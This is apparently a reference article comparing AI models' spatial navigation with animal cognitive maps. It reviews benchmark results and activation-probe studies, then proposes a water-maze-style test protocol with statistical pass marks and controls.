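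The striking figures for turned objects are weak evidence that the models keep old memories after a scene changes. In their final maps from the first visit, the two models gave the right facing direction 20.2% and 32.2% of the time, and guessing among four directions would give 25%. A model that can't see which way a chair faces has no reason to change its map when the chair turns. The figures for moved objects are better evidence because the models could see positions fairly well. By comparison, rats in the water maze can usually learn the platform's new position from a single visit.

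### Gaps in the map and changes nobody sees

A month earlier, *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) had tested route planning without exploration. GPT-5 drew a valid route in all 100 attempts on each of three text maps that showed every square. On two maps with some unknown squares, it succeeded in 100% and 93% of attempts. GPT-5 was impressively reliable, but the test covered only five maps.

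The unknown squares also don't test exploration, because the model couldn't go and look. It had to either assume they were passable or assume they were blocked, and then stick to that assumption. On the second map the goal lay beyond unknown squares, so "no path exists" was a correct answer for a model that had assumed they were blocked.

Han and colleagues also gave GPT-5 five frames from a walk. It identified the direction of a turn only 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between left and right. It scored 92% when it had to choose which of two pictures filled a gap in the sequence. A model can often do that by matching the picture to its neighbours, but to judge a turn it has to work out how the camera moved.

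A good map should also make it possible to predict how things will be arranged after a change. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, October 2026) shows models photographs of a real room, describes a change and asks about the result. For example, a question might be where the lamp will be relative to the door after someone moves the lamp. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 58.0% of the 3,862 questions correctly, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for guessing.

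Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 67.1% when nothing changed, 45.3% when a single object moved, turned or disappeared, and 69.4% when the whole layout rotated. Rotating the whole layout keeps the objects' positions relative to each other the same, so the model can apply one correction to every direction. Moving one object requires a better estimate of the distances between objects. When Li and colleagues added the room's three-dimensional measurements as text, the two proprietary models they tested this way scored an average of 30.7 points higher. Those models were evidently much better at calculating the effect of a change than at recovering the layout from photographs. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

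### Working on objects with a movable camera

*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) gives the newest models a different kind of interactive test. Its 36 families of tasks use interlocking bricks and mechanical puzzles. In one, the model threads an awkward shape through holes in several walls. In another, it counts the bricks in a pile that it can view only from low angles. The model never receives coordinates as text and has to read positions from rulers in the scene.

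The model has 100 turns and can take up to five actions in each. In most tasks, these can include moving the camera. If a piece hits something, the program stops the movement, restores the last valid state and shows a picture of the collision. The model can see its last ten turns of text, its last two images and a note that it rewrites as it goes.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the 44 hardest instances, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%. The other seven models averaged 25.6%, and the two weakest did no better than a program that chose valid actions at random (6.8%). Claude Opus 5.5 solved every instance it was able to finish; its three failures were runs that the researchers abandoned after repeated connection or server errors.

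One of those abandoned runs was on a gravity maze that none of the other nine models solved. The model has to turn a 4 × 4 × 4 maze with an opaque shell so that the two balls inside roll to the right places. Four lower-ranked models solved it once the researchers supplied a plan, so their difficulty was finding the sequence of turns, not carrying it out.

On other tasks, the main difficulty was knowing exactly where things were. Shi and colleagues gave seven models a correct plan, and then the plan together with exact positions. For the top three, the plan alone left collisions at an average of 5.2 per run, and adding the positions cut them to 0.5. The benefit varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 had little to gain because it already scored 95.7 out of 100 on these tasks without help, while Gemini 4 Argon rose from 36.3 to 95.3.

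Models did better when they could choose their viewpoint. With the camera locked, the top three models' success rate on tasks with many hidden parts fell from 68.4% to 47.4%. But looking around didn't always help. In 22% of the failed runs analysed, at least 60% of the model's actions were camera movements, and in another 24% the model kept hitting things.

In the best example of a model mapping something it couldn't see, the model has to guide a ring along a wire hidden behind a screen. It gets only a shadow from above, a rotated mirror image and the results of its collisions. Claude Opus 5.5 used each collision to locate the wire and correct its estimate of the wire's shape, and finished in 34 turns with 15 collisions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max tried the same strategy but misread the slope in the overhead view and hit the wire 93 times without finishing.

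### The same models on TuringSpace

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) tested SpaceAct's top three models on a different set of tasks, and people did better than all of them. The tasks are 125 spatial puzzles in the style of CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. In one, the player has to get a sofa round a corner in a corridor. The model sees screenshots, clicks and drags with a mouse, and submits its solution. Each puzzle comes in three versions with different layouts and objects.

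| Subject | SpaceAct, solved (%) | TuringSpace, average (%) | TuringSpace, all three versions solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.2 | 65.3 | 45.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.1 | 74.1 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.9 | 57.9 | 32.0 |
| People | not tested | 94.1 | 84.8 |

The last column gives the percentage of puzzles solved in all three versions, which measures consistency. If GPT-6 Astra's failures were random, it would solve all three versions of 41% of the puzzles (0.741³). It solved all three for 58.4%, so its failures cluster on particular puzzles. The human figure is close to the 83% (0.941³) that random failures would produce, but it combines three people who each played one version, so it doesn't show how consistent any one person is.

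GPT-6 Astra did worst on puzzles about change over time, in which the player steps through up to 16 frames and follows or predicts moving objects. It solved 52.0% of these puzzles, but it solved all three versions of only 24.0%. People averaged 94.7%. These puzzles also depend most on information from earlier screens.

Ding and colleagues attribute 57.1% of the top three models' failures to misreading the screen. They also examined 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models whose reasoning they could read in full. In 68% of these attempts, the models made the decisive mistake within the first two steps. They questioned this mistake in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. This resembles the inertia in Theory of Space, although failed attempts are bound to contain many uncorrected mistakes.

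### Why the two tests give different pictures

SpaceAct has no human scores, so nobody knows whether a person would score above or below 93.2%. The two studies therefore don't conflict over how models compare with people. But it is unclear why the same models solve fewer of the puzzles, which look much easier than SpaceAct's tasks and take people 33 seconds on average.

The results of the two tests differ partly because of how long the models could reason. Shi and colleagues ran the top three models at high or maximum reasoning settings, while Ding and colleagues used the medium setting. When Ding and colleagues varied the setting on one version of every puzzle, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.2% at the lowest setting to 83.2% at the highest, which is almost the same as its success rate on SpaceAct. They did not vary the setting for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the largest gap between the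 two tests, but the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% to 74.4%.

The tests also differ in how easily a model can discover and correct a misreading. In SpaceAct, a model that misjudges a distance usually hits something, sees where, and can try again from another angle. In many TuringSpace puzzles, the player marks an answer in a fixed scene and then submits it, so it may never discover a misreading. The locked-camera experiment suggests that this difference matters. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored 85.3% on the puzzles in which it moved objects and saw the result, and the same on those in which it had to imagine a rotation or fold.

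### Memory for places and careful notes

High scores on these two tests are weak evidence of memory for places. Nearly all the tasks are small-scale, meaning that the model views a structure or scene from outside, and it can often look again at anything it has forgotten. When Shi and colleagues removed the running note from six SpaceAct tasks, the average score of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon hardly changed (63.2 with the note, 63.4 without). Both models could still see their last ten turns, but they evidently didn't need a longer memory. The models that walked a simulated humanoid to its goal had to reach it, but they didn't have to show that they knew the layout.

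Theory of Space tests something closer to what an animal does, because the model has to relate objects in different rooms. But the record of its exploration stays in its input. In the text version, that record works like perfect notes, which the model can reread when it is asked a question. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.5% on this version, which shows that it could gather and combine such notes well, but not that it kept a map between exploring and answering. With images, it had to work out the positions itself, so its success is harder to attribute to note-taking, but it was also much less accurate, at 57.3%.

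For practical purposes, it hardly matters whether a model keeps a map internally or in written notes, since either can get it to its destination. For the comparison with animals, it matters whether the model worked out the spatial relations itself. A model that solves CheeseBench's radial arm maze by listing the arms it has visited needs only their labels. If a model looked round two rooms, worked out that the lamp was four squares east of the sofa, wrote this down and later used it to plan a new route, its notes would serve as a cognitive map. They would also be more durable than a rat's memory, so a model with notes should make different mistakes from a rat even if both succeed equally often.

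None of these studies shows a model using such notes to find a new route. Theory of Space can't show this because its rooms never form a loop, so only one route connects any two rooms and there is no shortcut to find.

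## Whether models hold maps in their internal states

The maps that models wrote down in Theory of Space were only a rough guide to what they had stored. Neuroscientists found place cells by recording from rats' brains, and researchers can do something similar with a neural network if its developer has published the parameters. They can read every number the network computes, change any of them and see what the model does next. Outside researchers can't do this with GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so they have worked with smaller or older models, some of which they trained themselves.

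### Reading internal states and changing them

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them over a series of steps called layers. To test whether the activations contain the model's position in a maze, researchers can run the model on many routes, record the activations, and train a small classifier to work out the position from the activations alone. This classifier is called an activation probe and is unrelated to the probe trials of the water maze. If it also gives the right position on routes left out of its training, the activations contain information about position.

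The model may still not use that information. A detective could work out where a walker has been from the mud on her boots, but the walker doesn't find her way by looking at them. A powerful probe can also compute a position that the model never computed. If the activations merely list the turns so far, for example, the probe could learn to add them up. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

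Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Researchers replace the activation pattern for one junction with the pattern for another and check the model's next move. If the model takes a turn that makes sense only at the second junction, and random changes rarely have this effect, the model was using its position to choose the turn.

### Place names in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On places left out of training, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location). R² was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City.

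A model could produce the worldwide result without storing any geometry. If its activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's location in training and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 50%. Leaving out countries raised the error from 7% to 16%, still well below 50%, so the activations contained more than country labels. When they left out a whole borough of New York, the error was 43%, not much better than chance.

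As Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates. They also found individual neurons that track location and others that track dates. Setting one date neuron to different values changed the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book, but this is evidence about time, not space. Llama-2 also learned from text that constantly mentions where cities are, so its coordinates are more like a memorised atlas than a rat's knowledge of a maze.

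### A taxi model that got lost

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a task much closer to navigation. They trained models from scratch on taxi directions in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each training example gives a start, a destination and a list of moves such as north or southwest, with no coordinates. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks.

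The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between 97% of new pairs of places, and an activation probe identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each move, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let it continue from there. The table gives the percentage of trips that were still valid.

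| Training data | No detours | 1% per move | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, at most about a third of trips that long would include one, and 31% of trips failed. So a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail, as it would be for a rat that had only memorised a series of turns.

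The random-walk model performed far better, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had no coherent map either. The street map they reconstructed from its trips included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a model with a correct map could have produced this through occasional mistakes, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

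### The map inside the taxi model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate street map in the activations of the random-walk model. At one layer, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. A linear probe could also predict where a given legal move would lead in 89% of cases, at intersections left out of the probe's training.

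To test whether the model used this information, they then "teleported" the taxi by editing the activations to indicate a different intersection next to the destination, from which the taxi would need a different move to arrive. In 200 test scenes, the model made the right move for the taxi's new position 93% of the time. It made that move only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit. A separate signal indicated the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

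The model got lost because its patterns for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the pattern for another intersection stronger, and the model then makes a move that would be legal there. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, which almost never occurs in the training data. These errors aren't random, which may explain why the map drawn from the model's trips looked worse than the one drawn from randomly corrupted routes.

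When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the model's true position, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on the hardest detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of its position explains some of the model's failures there but probably not most of them. The model was still more competent than its performance suggested, because the drawn map combined its information about the streets with its errors about its position.

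The criticism of the model trained on shortest routes still stands. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard, and the linear probe predicted the next intersection in 23.5% of cases. This model had usable information about the destination's direction but a poor map of the streets. The original probe had scored 91% on this model and 99% on the random-walk model, a gap too small to suggest how much the two models differed.

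During training, the random-walk model only predicted turns in recorded walks and never chose its own, so it is a good example of a model that developed a usable map through disembodied training. But it learned a single city from 91 million walks, which provides little evidence about whether a model can map an unfamiliar place from one visit.

### Random walks through unfamiliar grids

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on a million different 4 × 4 grids. Every place in a grid had a random two-letter name, so a model had to infer each layout from the walk in its input. One model learned to predict random walks. Two others received a walk through the grid and had to produce the shortest route between two places.

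On 5 × 5 grids, the random-walk model predicted 98.3% of steps correctly. Routes between opposite edges of these grids require four moves in the same direction, which can't occur on a 4 × 4 grid. The first shortest-route model found only 3.6% of these routes, while the second, which had extra training with random walks as input, found 78%. This comparison favours the random-walk model, because predicting any legal step is much easier than producing a whole route.

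The activations are better evidence that the models differ. In the random-walk model, a linear probe predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.15 at the first of the 12 layers and 0.93 at the eighth. The first shortest-route model had nearly identical activation patterns for places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid.

The researchers also erased the directions partway through the computation. They gave the random-walk model loops such as north, west, south, east, after which it had to name its starting place. They zeroed the activations for all the earlier direction words at the input to one layer at a time. If the model had worked out its position by that layer, erasing the directions should not reduce its accuracy. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, erasing the directions at early layers reduced accuracy almost to zero, while erasing them at the eighth layer or later had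 no effect. In a similar test of the shortest-route models, accuracy rose only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, so these models seem to have kept relying on the list of directions.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the random-walk model built a map, while the others kept computing their position from the path. The erasure test is good evidence that the models used different strategies. It shows that the random-walk model no longer needed the direction words by the eighth layer, but not that it had replaced them with coordinates. The loop task also requires only path integration, and the random-walk model never had to find a route to a goal. Its map-like activations are therefore weaker evidence of a cognitive map than the teleported taxi provides.

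In both the taxi and the grid studies, random walks led to more map-like activations than shortest routes did. Similarly, long practice on one task makes rats more likely to remember turns.

### Layouts that general-purpose models hold but barely use

Models trained only on routes may be a poor guide to general-purpose language models. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave open models a random walk over a hidden grid in which each square was an unrelated word, such as "city" or "wing". The models' activations for neighbouring words grew more alike, reflecting the grid's layout. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked them to apply it to another word.

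The open models got at most about 40% right on 4 × 4 grids. Some scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so they could apply the rule but could barely use the layout they had inferred. The task is hard because the walk lists only words, not directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason at length, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

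*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for maps in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids of up to 15 × 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, so the model had to read a map rather than build one. A probe took the model's activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square was a wall, open floor, the agent, the goal or outside the grid.

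A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, was right for about 70% of squares and for 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right for 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model stores the grid in a nonlinear form, but the linear probe's design makes this doubtful. Because the coordinates are added to its input, the linear probe can only divide a grid into one straight-edged region for each type of square. Walls scattered through a maze don't fit into one such region, so the probe would do badly however the model stored them.

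The nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned, while the next move became easier to read from the activations. This may be because the model needs less information about the grid once it has chosen a move.

It is unclear whether the model acted on the map that the probe recovered. Editing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves. Editing all layers at once did change them, but only at the tokens that showed the grid or just before the move. The model's moves were also optimal more often for the real grid (about 87%) than for the recovered one (82.5%). If the probe had accurately recovered the map guiding the model, the recovered grid should have fitted the moves at least as well as the real one. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and goal, but this makes almost any move easier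 to justify.

### Splicing two prompts together

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) used interventions to find out how models organise relations stated in a prompt. It tested 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, then asks how Alice is related to Carol. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

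The first experiment tested whether a model stores a relation as a fact about a particular person. The researchers ran a second prompt with the same structure, in which Daisy has a daughter, Eve, and Eve has a daughter, Fiona. They then replaced the activations for the first mention of Beth in the first prompt with those for Eve from the second. If the model had attached the fact "her mother is Daisy" to Eve, it should still name Daisy as her mother. If it stored the family structure separately from the names, Eve should take Beth's place, with Alice as her mother. The models named Alice and also treated Carol as Eve's daughter.

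The second experiment tested when a model combines two relations. It might work out each new person's place in the whole family as it reads, as in path integration. Or it might store each relation as a separate link and join the links only when a question requires it.

To separate these possibilities, Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in the first relation:

- **First prompt:** Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. Carol is Alice's granddaughter.
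- **Second prompt:** Alice has a mother, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. Carol is Alice's sister.

They kept the activations for the first relation from the first prompt and took those for the second relation from the second prompt. If the model had already computed Carol's place in the family, the activations from the second prompt would lead it to identify her as Alice's sister. If those activations encoded only that Carol was Beth's daughter, the model would combine this with the first prompt's relation and identify her as Alice's granddaughter.

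The models generally treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. They therefore seem to store relations mainly as pairwise links and combine them when needed, rather than placing everyone in a global coordinate system. Most exceptions were in the family-tree tasks, where some answers shifted towards those implied by the second prompt and a few matched them closely.

These tasks covered kinship, order (such as who is older), interactions that can be positive or negative, and equivalence. Each prompt involved only three people or things, and the models answered without first reasoning in writing. None of the tasks concerned physical space, so the results don't show how a model would store the layout of a building, where distances and angles matter.

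*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent spatial descriptions, such as "A is left of B, B is above C". With English prompts, the best linear probes for relative position reached an R² of about 0.38, while probes for orientation after a series of turns scored close to 0. The paper also found that the spatial information could influence answers but was fragmented and poorly integrated into them. Llama-3-8B had some of the highest probe scores but answered at most 4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A score that far below chance suggests the model often failed to answer in the required format, so its accuracy reveals little about its use of spatial information.

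### Would pairwise links count as a map?

Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, distinguish several kinds of spatial knowledge. Route knowledge is a series of turns at familiar places. A graph records which places connect, which lets the subject take new detours. A labelled graph adds rough local distances or angles. Survey knowledge puts every place in one consistent coordinate system, which lets the subject take accurate new shortcuts. The table applies these distinctions to the models.

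| Model | Evidence | Knowledge it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, place names | Activation probes | Approximate coordinates of well-known places, with no evidence of navigation |
| Taxi model, shortest routes | Probes, edits and detours | Mostly routes, plus the direction of the destination |
| Taxi model, random walks | Probes, edits and detours | A graph of the streets that guides its moves, plus the direction of the destination |
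| Small grid model, random walks | Probes and erasure | Coordinates that the model may use |
| GPT-OSS-20B, visible grid | Probes, mostly unsuccessful edits | A coarse copy of the grid, with its use not established |
| Larger open models, stated relations | Splicing | A graph of non-spatial relations that guides answers |

The random-walk taxi model comes closest to having a cognitive map. A linear probe can also predict latitude and longitude from its activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but Beckmann and colleagues don't show that the model uses these coordinates. The taxi must also keep to the streets, so it has no opportunity to take a direct route across open ground.

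Whether pairwise links would count as a map in an animal depends on the definition of a map. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* requires a map to give each location a unique place in something like a coordinate system, and the links that Qin and colleagues found would not meet that requirement. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, O'Keefe and Nadel were stricter and required the map to be Euclidean and innate. *Metric information in cognitive maps* uses a broader definition, which counts knowledge as a map if the subject can infer new routes and shortcuts from familiar segments, and includes graphs as one kind of map.

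A graph that records only which places are next to each other can be used to find a detour, but not the direction of a new shortcut. Adding distances and directions to the links would make it possible to work out that direction, but the links would then resemble the linked vectors that Bouchekioua and colleagues attribute to rats, and researchers disagree about whether those count as a map.

If a map required a global coordinate system, many people would also fail to qualify as having one. In Chrastil and Warren's study, people explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and then walked to named objects. When a path was blocked and they still reached the object, 90% of their routes were new. But in an earlier study in the same maze, when people had to walk straight to an object, their average error was about 70 degrees and half of them did little better than chance. So it would be unreasonable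 to deny that a model has a map just because it stores places as links. The stronger objection to calling Qin and colleagues' links a spatial map is that a relation such as "has daughter" includes neither a distance nor a direction.

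## How to design an animal-style test that could settle the question

A behavioural test, unlike an activation probe, works on any model that accepts images. The protocol described here is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it. It gives a vision-language model two tests, a version of the Morris water maze and a blocked-route test, with the controls animal researchers would expect.

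### The hall and the hidden goal

The first part of the test takes place in a simulated round hall, 20 metres across, with a plain floor and wall. Six unrelated objects, such as a water tower and a pine tree, stand outside at different distances and are visible above the wall. The hall is round and the light is overcast so that neither corners nor shadows reveal direction. The hall has no furniture because familiar objects hint at what is nearby. *Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out, for example, that a refrigerator suggests that the kitchen is near.

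Their benchmark, in which models move through a three-dimensional reconstruction of a university campus, has an interface worth copying. At each step the model receives three images (ahead, left and right) and replies with one or more actions. It can move one metre forward or back, turn 15 or 45 degrees, or stop. But the model also gets a photograph of its goal, so the task is to find a matching view rather than to remember where the goal is.

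The goal in the hall is an unmarked patch of floor two metres across. Only the scoring program stores the patch's position, and the program that draws the images never receives it. The patch covers 1% of the floor, which is within the range of 1% to 2% that Morris gives for the platform in a rat's pool.

The model finds the goal only if it uses a "search" action while standing on the patch. The water-maze equivalent is the Atlantis platform, which stays at the bottom of the pool until the rat has swum near the right spot for a set time. Morris reports that rats trained this way search in a highly focused way. Requiring a search action distinguishes a model that knows the place from one that only passes through it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the small model InternVL3.5-8B came within five metres of the goal in 48.6% of trials but stopped there in only 13.7%.

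Each layout has its own arrangement of objects and starts a fresh conversation, which runs as follows:

1. **Exploration.** The model has 100 actions to look around. There is no goal and no reward.
2. **Learning.** The goal appears, and the model has 20 trials to learn where it is. It starts from one of eight points around the wall, in random order and facing the wall. If it has not found the goal after 60 actions, the program walks it there and lets it look around.
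3. **Probe trial.** The program removes the goal without saying so and gives the model 60 actions.
4. **New location.** The goal moves to the opposite side of the hall for four trials.
5. **Visible goal.** A pole marks the goal, to check that the model can work the interface.

Most of this design follows an ordinary mouse experiment. In *Thiamine Deficiency Causes Long-Lasting Neurobehavioral Deficits in Mice*, each mouse swam four trials a day for five days. If a mouse had not found the platform within a minute, the experimenters guided it there and left it for ten seconds to look at the surroundings.

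Those experimenters began the probe trial in the quadrant opposite the platform's old position, so a subject that always went straight across would reach the correct quadrant without remembering anything. To prevent this, the program here chooses the starting point and the goal's quadrant independently.

A second set of layouts has no exploration phase. If the models that explored find the goal sooner after their first visit to it than those that didn't, they learned something useful about the hall without reward, much as Tolman and Honzik's rats did in their maze.

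### The probe trial in numbers

The main score is whether the model's first search in the probe trial falls in the quadrant that used to contain the goal. Because the program picks that quadrant at random for every layout, a model with no memory of the goal has exactly a 25% chance of being right, even if it always searches below the water tower.

With 40 layouts, such a model would average 10 correct first choices. The probability that it gets at least *k* right is the sum, from *i* = *k* to 40, of

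C(40, *i*) × 0.25^*i* × 0.75^(40 − *i*)

where C(40, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* layouts out of 40.

| Correct first choices | How often chance does at least this well |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6% |
| 17 | 1.2% |
| 18 | 0.5% |

The pass mark is 18 out of 40 (45%), the lowest score that random guessing would reach in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

Passing shows that the model remembers something about the goal's location, but not how well. Failing is weaker evidence, because a model that is right half the time in the long run would pass only 79% of experiments, while one that is right 60% of the time would pass 98%. The pass mark also assumes one attempt. If ten models with no memory of the goal took the test, there would be a 4.6% chance that at least one passed.

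All this depends on using 40 different layouts. Suppose an experimenter used four layouts and ran each ten times, and the model always searched below the water tower. It would make the same choice in all ten runs of a layout, so it would get either all ten right or none. The chance that it would get at least two layouts right by luck, and so score at least 20 out of 40, is 26%. With the same pass mark, a model with no memory would pass about once in four experiments, instead of once in two hundred with 40 layouts.

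*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) gives success rates out of 100 trials, with ten runs on each of ten mazes. This is a sensible way to measure how reliably a model solves a given maze, but it provides less evidence about new mazes than 100 different ones would. In general, *n* trials with *m* runs per maze are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent trials, where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same maze. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 trials are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. If every run of a maze gives the same result, they are equivalent to 10.

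### The blocked route

The second part uses another 40 new layouts, all in buildings with high-walled corridors. It begins with a detour test, a design that Bouchekioua and colleagues trace to Hsiao in 1929. Hsiao's rats knew a short, a middle and a long route to food, and the short and middle routes shared their final stretch. After running into a block on that stretch while taking the short route, the rats turned back and overwhelmingly took the long route without first trying the middle one.

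The model learns three such routes and then encounters the block. In half of the layouts, the block is on the shared stretch, so the long route is correct. In the other half, it comes before the two routes join, so the middle route is correct. A model that always prefers one route will therefore be right half the time. The pass mark is 28 out of 40, which such a model would reach in 0.8% of experiments.

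A detour requires knowing only which corridors connect, but a novel shortcut also requires knowing the directions between places. In the shortcut test, the model first learns about three rooms, A, B and C, each with its own mural. On some trips it walks between A and B, and on others between B and C, where the reward is. The screen goes dark between trips, so no single trip includes both A and C. The program then puts the model in A, locks the usual exit and opens four new doors facing different directions. Each door leads into a corridor that bends out of sight, and the one facing C leads directly there. Only the first door the model enters counts, so chance is 25% and the pass mark is again 18 out of 40.

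The program must also choose the correct door without relying on the turns that earned rewards in training. Bouchekioua and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Singer, Abroms and Zentall in which 15 of 20 rats took the correct new path. But the correct turn had also brought food in training, so the rats may have been repeating a habit.

### Controls for the rival explanations

The first requirement in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* is novelty, which is easy to establish in a simulation because the program records every position the model has occupied. Testing the rival explanations below requires extra trials, which should use separate sets of 40 layouts so that they don't affect the main score.

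Xu and colleagues' mice could rely on path integration because they always started from the same door while learning. *Building a cognitive map through self-motion* (Krishnan and Cowan, 2024), a commentary on that study, describes this fixed relation between start and goal as the condition under which the mice formed their map. Varying the starting point removes the fixed relation. A model could still get its bearings from the landmarks once and then track its position from its own movements, so the program also moves the model partway through some probe trials without telling it.

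Suppose the goal is 6 metres east of the model. The screen goes dark for one step, and the program moves the model 8 metres north. A model that only adds up its own movements will walk 6 metres east and search 8 metres north of the goal. One that uses the landmarks to correct its position will walk 10 metres diagonally to the goal.

The lamp in Tolman's sunburst maze stood behind the food, and Bouchekioua and colleagues note that rats could simply have run towards this landmark. Wilson and Wilson tried a version of the test on people in 2018, without a light above the goal, and failed to reproduce Tolman's result. A control group that could see the light was more likely to choose the correct path.

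In the hall, the program can rotate all six objects by a quarter turn around the centre, as water-maze researchers do with objects hung inside a curtain. A model that uses the objects should then search one quadrant further round. The program can also remove one object at a time. A model that walks towards a single object will fail when that object is removed, but one that uses the whole arrangement should still find the goal whichever object is missing. With all six removed, every model's score should fall to chance, which is 25%. If a model scores higher, something else in the images is revealing where the goal is.

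**Checking that the input doesn't reveal the goal.** In Bugaud's water maze, a search program could read the platform's position from its input. The test proposed here must prevent that. To check, the experimenters train an image classifier on thousands of other layouts with the goal locations labeled, then have it guess the goal in 10,000 new layouts from the probe-trial images alone. If those images contain no trace of the goal, the classifier's accuracy should be within about a percentage point of chance, which is 25%. A higher score could mean, for instance, that the floor is slightly darker where the goal used to be.

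The scientific literature describes the classic mazes extensively, so a model may have memorised that path 6 was correct in the sunburst maze. The program therefore generates new mazes after the model's release, and the experimenters publish them only after the test. To check for recall, they can give the model the sunburst maze and its mirror image, with the paths numbered from the same side. A model that relies on the literature would favour path 6 in both.

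### Written grids, notes and code

A model might also write out a plan of the hall as text and search it step by step. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested models on 100 pictures of mazes seen from above. GPT-5.5 solved 96 with reasoning set to medium but only 15 with reasoning off. In the visible reasoning, which came from Claude models, a model typed out the maze as a grid and then tried one path after another. When told not to do this and to trace the route by eye instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still wrote out a grid.

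Rodríguez Salgado infers that GPT-5.5 also searches a grid, because the model solves more mazes when it can reason longer and often fails on very long paths. This is weaker evidence than the Claude example, since almost any method would need more steps for a longer path. But the Claude example is enough to show that instructions don't reliably prevent the strategy, so the experimenter has to change what the model can use and run the whole protocol under each condition.

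| Condition | What the model can use | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | All its earlier images and actions, with no written reasoning | It can return to a place or choose a new route without writing out a layout |
| Notes | The same, plus unlimited reasoning and a notes file | It can work out a layout from first-person views and use what it has written |
| Notes and code | The same, plus the ability to write and run programs | The complete agent can navigate, by whatever method |

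The earlier images stay available in all three conditions. A model with neither the images nor notes would have no record of the hall, so its failure would be meaningless. The images-only condition isn't possible for every model, because some, including the Gemini models that Rodríguez Salgado tested, use hidden reasoning that users cannot turn off.

The first condition is the closest to a rat's situation, but the second is just as relevant to whether a model has a cognitive map. If a model succeeds only with code, the result is harder to interpret, because the program could have done much of the spatial work, for example by calculating the camera's position. The experimenters should keep the code so they can check whether it did.

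### A fair comparison with animals

Laboratories already have the raw data for a comparison, because an overhead camera records a rat's whole path in the water maze. The experimenters should obtain each animal's path on every trial and score it with the same program that scores the model. Rats have no equivalent of the model's search action, so the shared measure would be the proportion of the probe-trial path in each quadrant.

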